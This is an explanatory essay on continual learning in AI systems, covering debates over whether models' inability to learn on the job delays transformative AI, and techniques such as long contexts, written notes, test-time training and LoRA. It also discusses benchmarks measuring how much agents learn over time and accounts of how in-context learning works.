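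Better engineering can get more research out of a fixed supply of chips. The same interviews suggest that AI could improve the design of experiments, remove subtle bugs and analyse results faster, so that a lab wastes fewer runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better architectures, training methods and data could make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware. If so, progress need not wait for better chips, but this does not establish how many experiments each improvement takes.

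Cotra's estimate was more cautious than Kokotajlo's. She doubted that a system which appeared to do an OpenAI engineer's work would make research ten times faster at first. She expected tenfold and eventually hundredfold gains later, once labs had reorganised their work around such systems and the systems had helped improve themselves.

Limited computation would also make it harder to keep models up to date. A lab that produced new ideas ten times as fast might not have enough computation to train new models ten times as often. Between training runs, its models would have to learn about the new ideas from prompts and notes, and so would depend more heavily on the in-context learning that Cotra considered weak.

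## The case that the missing ability delays transformative AI

Cotra came to think that AI could greatly speed up research before it learned efficiently. Critics of this view believe that ordinary jobs, including research, depend largely on what people learn on the job, and that a model that cannot learn this way will remain a tool for people who can.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reached this view after spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model well, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. The models did not improve with practice, and rewording their instructions helped little. He compares this to teaching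 the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each one away after a single failed attempt and writing instructions for the next.

Patel's disappointment could have any of three causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Possible fault | How it would show | What might remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| Models forget | A model learns a writer's taste in one session and starts from nothing in the next | Longer contexts, better notes or weight updates |
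| Models learn slowly | A model needs thousands of practice problems to gain a skill that a person picks up in a week | Methods that get more from each example, or enough data and computation to compensate |
| Models cannot form new concepts | More training gives a model only ideas that people have already written down | Perhaps a different kind of algorithm |

### Forgetting

When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for about four paragraphs. He rewrites each one and shows the model his version, after which it starts to make good suggestions. In-context learning works quite well here from only a few examples, but what the model learned is lost when the session ends. Summaries do not fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses a long session into a summary, and Patel found that it often undid a hard-won optimisation because the summary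 left out the reason for it.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that a model's weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of its training text, whereas the prompt is like working memory. He thinks people turn the day's working memory into lasting knowledge during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. By Patel's figures, a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token it read in training but stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than learning, but they suggest that a lab could train a model on yesterday's session and still lose the details that made the session useful.

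The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), replied that if a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and add it to every new session. A programmer could likewise write the reason for an optimisation in the code, though Mowshowitz did not know whether this worked yet. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks. An AI could run the training itself, but no company had made this easy to use.

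These replies seem convincing for the podcast, where one person with fairly stable taste keeps producing corrected drafts. They are less convincing for skills that leave little written record, such as playing the saxophone. Even there, Mowshowitz notes, a user can restart the same model from the same state as often as they like, which no music teacher can do with a pupil.

### Learning slowly

Patel (2025) makes a broader argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, based on how AI companies spend their money. He describes an industry that now builds practice tasks on which models learn by reinforcement to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People do not need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. He defines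 AGI as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

A lab that expected models to learn like people in three years could still have reason to train Excel skills now, because it could earn money from them until then. Training a skill in advance can also be efficient, since the lab pays once and every copy of the model has the skill. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace.

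His example comes from a dinner with a biologist, who had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argued that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. If a pipeline costs $100,000, a web browser with a million users can spread that cost to ten cents per user, but a single laboratory would have to pay all of it.

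Automated fine-tuning would reduce this burden, perhaps by a lot, but the biologist would still have to say which dots are macrophages. If the model needs five hundred labelled cells whenever the laboratory changes its stain, she may prefer to do the work herself, whereas labelling five would be no trouble. The macrophage example is therefore mainly about sample efficiency, and a better memory would not help much.

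Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models are a more extreme version of the first. Labs train them on every competition problem ever set and then generate more, so their success in competitions is weak evidence of how they will do elsewhere.

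This is close to Erdil's concern in *AI Timelines* that weak transfer would limit what AI contributes to research. If transfer is weak, a lab has to train a model on each new skill almost from scratch, however many skills the model already has. That may be practical for a job that needs fifty skills that seldom change, but not for one that needs a slightly different hundred every month.

Like Cotra, Sutskever doubted that evolution had prepared people for recent skills such as mathematics and programming, though he thought it might explain their advantage in vision and movement. He also noted that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, and suggested this is because people have a reliable sense of how well they are doing. A model trained on a long task may get no feedback until the end.

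*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager has already had about two decades of pretraining. But a trained language model has a head start too, so we should compare how much experience each needs to learn another skill. The industry that Patel describes is some evidence that models need a lot, though labs may be spending more on each skill than they have to.

Greenblatt thinks the gap is one of degree. He argues that people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do much the same for a model. Models judge their own work less reliably and gain less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning on the job was what held most AI systems back. In mid-2025 they could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, which leaves little time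 to learn from experience. That argument gets weaker as models take on longer tasks, because an engineer who spends a month on a project learns much of what they need along the way.

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel still saw no clear sign that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and he attributed progress more to wider and better training data. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI. Even if Patel is right about sample efficiency, he could be wrong about the delay if labs can keep buying enough data to cover the work that matters.

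### Forming new concepts

A model might remember everything and learn quickly from examples, yet never come up with an idea that nobody had given it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues something like this against Abram Demski in their dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). He observes that children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and only then attach the word to it, whereas he thinks language models mostly copy the concept from people's writing. More training gives models more partial concepts, but this takes a great deal of data and mostly adds what the data already contains. He expects continual training of the same kind to have the same limits, because a model would still not quickly form new concepts or rework old ones to fit a new situation.

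His explanation is that mathematicians rarely write down the false starts that led to a proof, which is close to what Cotra said of biology papers. This fits what Demski had noticed when discussing category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model. He found no errors when they discussed textbook material, but the model made basic mistakes once his questions departed from the textbook. He had not yet repeated those conversations with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

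Demski nevertheless thought models were slightly creative and would become more so. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which did not appear in that data. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had merely connected a new name to ideas it already had.

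That seems a fair description of the experiment, but many human concepts are also new combinations of old ones. Anyone who claims that new concepts differ in kind from recombinations needs a test that separates them. Demski worried that critics could always define creativity as whatever models had not yet done, and asked whether a benchmark of analogies could resolve the dispute. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether Benson-Tilsen has identified a separate fault or an extreme case of slow learning.

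Karpathy gives a more concrete example from his work on nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that he wrote in 2025 and that covers every step of building a small chatbot. It trains on eight chips at once, and he wrote his own routine to keep them synchronised. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard tool for this, which he didn't need. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, since the code they were working on already used his routine. Karpathy blamed their memory of how people usually write such programs, and he suspects that models would handle unfamiliar work better if they had less knowledge. His experience shows that habits from training can override what is in the prompt, but not that the models were unable to understand his design.

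### From a missing ability to a delay

Patel estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He does not accept that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology, because they hire strangers all the time. He argues that a model that learned like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. Mowshowitz replied that firms would reorganise their work around what models can do. He also noted that firms already spend a lot on teaching people. A doctor trains for many years, and many employees earn their employer nothing at first, but hardly anyone had put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job.

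These arguments do not address Cotra's route, in which AI automates AI research first and the resulting systems solve the learning problem. Patel finds that very implausible. He argues that people have failed to find the algorithm for general intelligence for most of a century, and he does not see how an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could find it. He adds that a lab expecting to automate research soon would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. Kokotajlo considered this his only serious disagreement with Patel's June essay. He expected superhuman coders to speed up algorithmic progress so much that flexible learning would follow within the same year.

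Patel's incredulity is a weak argument by itself, because an inventor does not need to have the ability that the invention provides. Natural selection produced excellent learners without understanding anything. But it did so through an immense search, and nobody knows how much smaller a search by AI researchers would be.

Greenblatt also expects full automation of AI research to come before AI matches the best people at learning on the job. Labs can compensate with computation, artificial practice tasks and far more data than a person could use. He thinks matching people at learning would be more than enough for full automation. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes, so a model that learned as much as a person from the same experience and computation would quickly surpass everyone.

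Benson-Tilsen doubts that automating the routine work would even double the speed of research towards general intelligence. He thinks the missing ideas are the kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once. Demski sees no reason to assume that AI needs such big ideas. Researchers often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through modest improvements, and in work on AI capabilities they can test an idea and try again if it fails. Their disagreement depends largely on how many big ideas are still missing, which neither of them can measure.

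Once AI starts making discoveries, it will have no human writing about its new methods to learn from. Forethought thinks that progress would still accelerate, because a similar handicap would apply at every stage. If three advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. This reasoning fails if the handicap grows as AI moves further from anything people have written about, as someone who thinks models cannot form new concepts should expect.

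Patel's view implies a delay followed by very fast change. Once models can learn on the job, copies in different workplaces could combine what they learn, so a single model might come to know every job in the economy. But he expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3, with diminishing returns as more copies do similar work. For example, the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less.

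## The case that longer contexts, written notes and weight updates will supply it

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that AI must learn like an employee before it changes the economy. In a February 2026 interview, Patel said his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and asked when a model would be able to do the same. Amodei replied that models already have two substitutes for this. Training gives them far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning resembles learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also saw a good chance that models would learn on the job within a year or two, and guessed, at roughly even odds, that AI would match an editor with six months' experience in one to three years.

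Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him calling continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle researchers find too attractive to leave alone. He expects that simply scaling up present systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

Amodei's main evidence comes from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and he rarely hears them complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view. If a model can learn by reading the codebase what a new engineer takes six months to learn, then in-context learning can replace those six months on the job.

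But the outside contractors in METR's side experiment were far slower than the code's maintainers, even though they could read the code too. The AI systems METR tested in 2025 performed more like the contractors. Amodei's engineers were using newer models, so both observations could be accurate.

Developers could extend in-context learning by keeping more in the prompt, having the model write notes, or updating its weights after deployment. All three mainly address the "short term" part of Amodei's description. It is less clear whether they also make the learning stronger.

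### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest way to stop a model forgetting is never to remove anything from its prompt. The model reads its prompt through a mechanism called attention. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query q with the key k of every earlier token, and adds up their values v in proportion to how well they match:

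output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

and d is the length of the lists. The model can therefore look up the exact wording of anything in the prompt, which it could not do from a summary.

Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so a prompt twice as long needs four times as many. The model also has to keep every key and value in memory, in the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

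We can estimate how much context a month of office work would fill using figures from an Epoch AI essay on very long contexts. An agent that records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens an image produces 500 tokens a second. Alternatively, counting only words, a person might read 30,000 tokens a day and think another 60,000. The table is based on twenty eight-hour working days and Patel's earlier figure of 320 kilobytes per token for a version of Llama 3.

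| Form of the record | Tokens per day | Tokens per month | Memory for keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read and thoughts put into words | 90,000 | 1.8 million | 0.6 terabytes |
| Screenshots | 14.4 million | 288 million | 92 terabytes |

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. One worker's text record would fill about seven of these chips, and the screenshots would fill more than 1,100. The screenshots would also need about 25,600 times as many comparisons as the text. A sensible record would fall somewhere in between, since most screenshots are nearly identical to the one before, while a transcript leaves out much of what the worker saw. Some newer models also store less per token than Llama 3.

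Amodei said that a million tokens can amount to days or weeks of human learning. That is right for text, but screenshots use up a million tokens in about half an hour.

According to Transformer, the longest windows on sale hold one to two million tokens, about enough for the month of text. Epoch reported that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, which would make room for the month of screenshots in about a year and a half. Windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, but Patel told Amodei that they then stayed roughly the same for two years. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro already offered two million tokens, and Epoch notes that Google DeepMind withheld a ten-million-token version because it cost too much to run.

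### Using a long context well

A model may have the relevant fact in its prompt and still fail to use it. Epoch notes that in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, some models start behaving erratically and lose large sums long before their context window is full. Users see something similar in long conversations, where a model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes until they start a new chat. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) attributes such failures to the model not reliably carrying evidence forward to where it is needed, and not just to a lack of space in the context window.

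When Patel raised this, Amodei called long context an engineering problem. He said a developer that trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones should expect worse results, and can avoid this by training on longer contexts. Such training takes more computation, and Patel wondered whether a lab would then get through fewer examples with the same amount.

Longer training contexts can also make a model worse at other tasks. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained small language models on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only how much text a model saw at once. Scores on general language understanding and factual questions peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and then fell, while text prediction peaked at about 8,000. Their explanation is that when a model can find an answer in its context, training stores less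 of that knowledge in its weights.

They tested this more directly by fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters on questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and they varied how many were from the right field. Models trained with more documents from the right field did better when given helpful documents at test time, but worse when given none. These models were also more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

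These experiments used much smaller models than the ones Amodei has in mind. The tests of the book-trained models also used short prompts, so the scores do not show that those models would have handled a long prompt badly. And someone who wants a model to learn from its prompt may welcome greater reliance on the prompt. The weakness with misleading documents matters more, because after an agent has spent several months at a company, some of its context will be out of date.

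### Written notes

An agent that cannot keep everything can keep a summary. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, argues that this, together with long contexts, can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *When Memories Get Good* sets out the procedure:

1. The agent does a task, with everything it encounters in its context.
2. When it finishes, it writes a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", and a detailed account of what it did and learned.
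3. The memories go into the prompt of every later session, while the detailed account stays on disk.
4. A later session searches the disk when it needs the details.

The post's example is a model with a million-token context window, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model did ten tasks a day and each added 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half would fill up in 50 days. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would take 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

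An agent that keeps only 1,000 tokens from a 500,000-token task in its prompt has to choose what to keep before it knows what the next task will be. A warning message that looked harmless on Monday may explain a crash on Friday. The detailed account may still mention the warning, but that only helps if the agent thinks to look. Some systems automatically search for notes that resemble the current task, but this works less well when an old lesson applies to a problem that looks different.

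According to the post, the notes models write today are poor because good notes are hard to write. A model must distinguish what it learned during the task from what a fresh copy would already know, and predict how that copy will react to the note. Reading notes also takes skill. The author found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up notes that had nothing to do with the conversation.

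Both skills seem trainable. The author proposes having a model write notes, giving them to fresh copies of the model on a mixture of similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the model for the copies' combined score, minus a penalty for length. The author has not tried this, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another forum post, describes a related method called Context-Folding. It trains an agent to split off parts of a job and keep only a short summary of each finished part, which reduces the context the agent needs at any moment about tenfold.

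*When Memories Get Good* also argues that people need long-term memory mainly because their working memory is so small. A model with an enormous working memory might not need it. This seems right for facts, such as which language a client prefers, but a skill such as recognising a macrophage at a glance is hard to write down. Epoch's essay acknowledges that text summaries lose much of this tacit knowledge. It suggests that a model might instead store optimised keys and values, which can hold more than words can, or use idle time to rework its record of recent experience.

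### Changing the weights

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it reads. It trains on the prompt by next-token prediction, as in its original training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a version of this method.

The model reads the prompt in chunks. As it reads chunk i with its current weights Wᵢ₋₁, it predicts each next token, and ℓᵢ measures how wrong the predictions were. It then makes a small correction,

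Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁),

where ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. It reads the next chunk with the corrected weights. Because the weights now carry information from earlier chunks, the model needs direct access only to recent text, and the time per token does not grow with the length of the prompt.

An ordinary model would probably learn little from a few such steps, so the developer prepares it by meta-learning. During the original training, the developer chooses the starting weights W₀ to minimise the sum of ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁) over many long documents, so that the model predicts each chunk well after learning from the chunks before it. This resembles the meta-learning in Cotra's 2020 report, except that the model gets feedback on its learning at every chunk rather than only at the end of a long episode.

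With a context of 128,000 tokens, the method ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. It also predicted text slightly better, and kept this advantage as the context grew. But a low average error does not guarantee that a model can recall a particular invoice number from 100,000 tokens earlier. Hope, a Google design that also learns in its weights and can do without attention altogether, still does worse than standard attention at finding single facts in a long text, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

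This method was designed for a long document. To learn a job the same way, a model would have to retain its updated weights between sessions and keep changing them for months, which leads to catastrophic forgetting.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns something new can suddenly lose what it knew before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to experiments in 1989, in which researchers trained a network on one task after another. The cause is that the same weights store many different things. Suppose g_new is the gradient of the error on the new material and g_old the gradient of the error on the old. One training step of size η on the new material changes the old error by approximately

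−η (g_old · g_new).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the old error falls too, so the model has transferred what it learned. If they conflict, the old error rises. The training step doesn't prevent this, because it no longer includes the old material. For example, a model that trains for a month on German customer emails may start answering English ones in German.

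Developers can mix some of the original training data back in with the new, which works but adds computation to every update. Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might add the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have less than 1% as many numbers. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Transformer's article compares LoRA to sticking notes in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes but will not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

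Sparse updates are meant to change only the weights that matter for the new material. *The Continual Learning Problem*, a set of notes on a post by the researcher Jessy Lin, describes layers made up of millions of tiny memory units. The model uses only a few of them for any input, and a developer can fine-tune only those few. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a later interview with the founders of her start-up, Engram, Lin says the commercial aim is for a model to recall a company's private data as well as it recalls the capital of France.

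Hope instead divides its weights into groups that change at different speeds, so that the fast ones can absorb new material while the slow ones preserve the old. In one experiment, Google's researchers gave a modified Llama 3 model material on two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu once Kalamang was added, so a model can forget within its context as well as in its weights. With weights that changed at three different speeds, it did almost as well as if it had studied only one language.

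Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". The methods still rely on people to prepare the data. Google did not test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings, and the largest version it trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020.

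Even if forgetting were prevented, there would also be too little data, because a day's work is a tiny amount of text to train on. A model can make more by rewriting that text as paraphrases, questions and worked examples, and training on those. This is likely to help with facts, but the model can only write what it has understood. If it drew the wrong lesson from a failed test, the exercises it writes will teach that lesson too.

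In-context learning might reduce how much a model forgets when its weights are updated. In a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that weight updates can be more precisely targeted when the model can tell from its context what task it faces. For example, if the prompt shows that the customer is German, the model makes fewer errors about which language to use, so the updates push it less towards German in general. This is the useful side of the trade-off that Uzunoglu and colleagues found. When a model can read information from its context, training changes its weights less, which protects old knowledge but may mean that less of the new knowledge lasts.

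### What companies have put into products

Long contexts and written notes are widely used. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists several kinds of notes. ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, which they read at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents load a file of instructions about the project, and when their context fills up they compress hours of work into a few thousand tokens.

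Weight updates are much rarer. Google lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with LoRA, but this is a separate training job on data they have collected. The same post reported in early 2026 that no leading model updated its weights during use. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, still describes memory and skill files as the way current agents such as Codex learn.

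Updating the weights separately for each customer is expensive. A company saves money by passing many customers' requests through the same weights at once, and it loses much of that saving if each customer has different ones. Updates also raise a safety problem, because, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at the World Economic Forum in Davos, tests done before release may not hold for a model that has changed since. Notes partly avoid both problems, because the weights stay the same and a customer can read and delete the notes.

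### Whether learning accumulates

Agents do improve over several hours on one task. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) let five models work on 134 realistic tasks for up to 12 hours and found that the average score closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the time in hours, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. The fitted curves give these scores out of 100:

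| Model | After 1 hour | After 12 hours | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 51 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 48 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 39 | 52 |
| GLM 5.1 | 21 | 38 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 31 | 34 |

On this curve, Opus 4.8 gains only about three points in the last six hours. GLM 5.1 has the highest ceiling, but that ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any score it reached in 12 hours. An agent also gets more work done in 12 hours than in one, so part of the rise would have happened without any learning.

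Separating learning from ability requires comparing an agent that remembers its earlier work with the same agent starting afresh each time. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with six sequences of related problems. One has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, another has 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and a third has 19 bugs or requests in one codebase. Each sequence contains something to discover that an agent could not have known from training. In the database, for instance, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through the questions, the tables change, and the agent has to unlearn part of what it knew.

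The reward measures how well the agent does on each problem. For the database, it is the share of a budget of 15 queries that the agent did not need. A strong model can earn a high reward without learning anything, as Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, points out. The benchmark therefore also reports the gain, which in normalised form is

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without),

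where r_with is the average reward with memory, r_without the same system's average without it, and r_max the highest possible. Suppose an agent saves a third of its queries without memory and two thirds with it. If the maximum is 1, its gain is one half, because it achieved half the improvement open to it. The normalised reward uses the same formula but always compares with GPT-5.4 without memory, so that all systems start from the same baseline.

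The latest table on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page covers 12 systems and 301 problems. "Plain context" means the system keeps the whole history in its prompt.

| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 24.1 | $39 |
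| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Mem0 (extracts and retrieves notes) | GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | 15.5 | $8 |
| ACE (maintains a playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 12.0 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 8.1 | $13 |
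| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6 | 3.6 | $15 |

All twelve systems learned something, but none achieved more than a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. That holds for most of the table, but Claude Code equals plain context on gain, and Mem0 has a higher gain than plain context with the same model. Mem0's reward is lower because its baseline without memory is lower. The paper's version of the table gives margins of error of four to nine points on the leading rewards, so the order at the top is uncertain.

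The comparison also favours plain context because most sequences have only tens of problems. The history therefore often fits in the window, and notes are most useful when it doesn't.

These results don't support Lambert's expectation that scaling alone will provide continual learning. Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two Claude models, gained no more than Sonnet 4.6. But the two models are about the same age, and the table includes nothing as recent as Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

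The agents' failures to learn are more informative than the ranking. The leading system improved clearly at forecasting furniture sales and mapping radio channels, but barely improved at poker or fixing the codebase. On the codebase, it may have learned little from experience, or it may have had little use for its memories because it could find what it needed in the code each time, as Amodei would expect. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents keep an early mistaken belief about the database after their answers were marked wrong.

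The benchmark splits the gain into what survives a change in conditions and what comes from adapting to the new ones. Sonnet with a notepad was best at carrying lessons across a change but slower to adapt, while plain context adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with plain context carried over almost nothing. This suggests that notes and long contexts may complement each other. The benchmark has not yet tested any method that updates weights. Snorkel is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, and without them nobody can say how far a 24% gain falls below a person's.

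Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes a different benchmark, with a similar name, that tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests something closer to a job, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. All 17 systems tested had fixed weights and could learn only through notes, skills and other saved material. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure.

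These scores look low partly because one failure ends the task. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the tasks, very close to the actual result. The scores therefore fit an agent that gets neither better nor worse, but also one that learns from each assignment while the assignments get harder. The feedback and second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 points, but a second attempt might have helped even without the feedback. Rerunning the later assignments without the agent's saved notes would show how much it had learned from the earlier ones.

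## How well models learn new material placed in the context

Long contexts and written notes help an agent only if it can learn from what it reads. Researchers disagree about what a model does with new material in its prompt. Some think it uses the material to select a task it already learned in training, while others think it runs a learning algorithm on the material while its weights stay fixed. If models can only select tasks they already learned, they will struggle once AI research produces tasks unlike any in their training data.

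### Selecting a task or learning one

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) set out the selection account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A training document usually keeps to one topic and style, so predicting its next word well involves inferring both from the words so far. A model can treat worked examples in the same way, by inferring which task would have produced them:

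p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(answer | task k, prompt) · p(task k | prompt).

The sum runs over the tasks the model learned in training, and the last factor is each task's probability given the prompt. This inference needs very few examples. Suppose two tasks start equally likely and each example is four times as probable under the right one. The odds in favour of the right task are then 4 to 1 after one example and 1,024 to 1 after five. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove under mild assumptions that examples can identify a familiar task at an exponential rate like this. Selection would explain why a single pair of sentences raised GPT-3's French-to-English score so much.

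Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known evidence for the learning account in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on numbers instead of text. Each prompt contained a series of inputs xᵢ with their outputs w · xᵢ, where w was a list of 20 random numbers. The model then predicted the output for one more input about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. Every prompt had a new w, so the model could not have stored the answers in training.

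*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes such systems as meta-learning in two loops, with weight updates in the outer loop and adaptation to the prompt in the inner one. It may seem odd that fixed weights can carry out the inner loop. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed one way in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a program fits w to the examples by gradient descent, starting from zero. One step of size η on half the squared error gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the output for xᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

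w · x = Σ (xᵢ · x) ηyᵢ.

This has the same form as attention, Σ aᵢvᵢ, if the value vᵢ is ηyᵢ and the match aᵢ is xᵢ · x, without the exponential. So one layer of this simplified attention can do one step of gradient descent on the prompt, and a stack of layers can do several. This shows that a transformer can run a learning algorithm, but not that a large language model runs this one on ordinary text.

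The two accounts make different predictions about a task outside the training set. Suppose a model has trained only on y = 2x and y = −x, and its prompt shows that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. If the model selects from the tasks it trained on, it will settle on y = 2x, the closer of the two, and answer 6 for an input of 3, whereas if it learns the new task it will answer 9.

### Examples with the wrong labels

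Researchers first tried to tell the accounts apart in real language models by changing the examples in the prompt. A typical prompt contains several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to label.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by five percentage points or less. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead reversed the labels or replaced them with unrelated words.

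| Labels in the examples | What pure selection predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The model labels reviews about as well as before | Accuracy barely fell |
| Reversed | The model keeps using the labels in their normal sense | Small models did this, but large ones followed the reversed labels |
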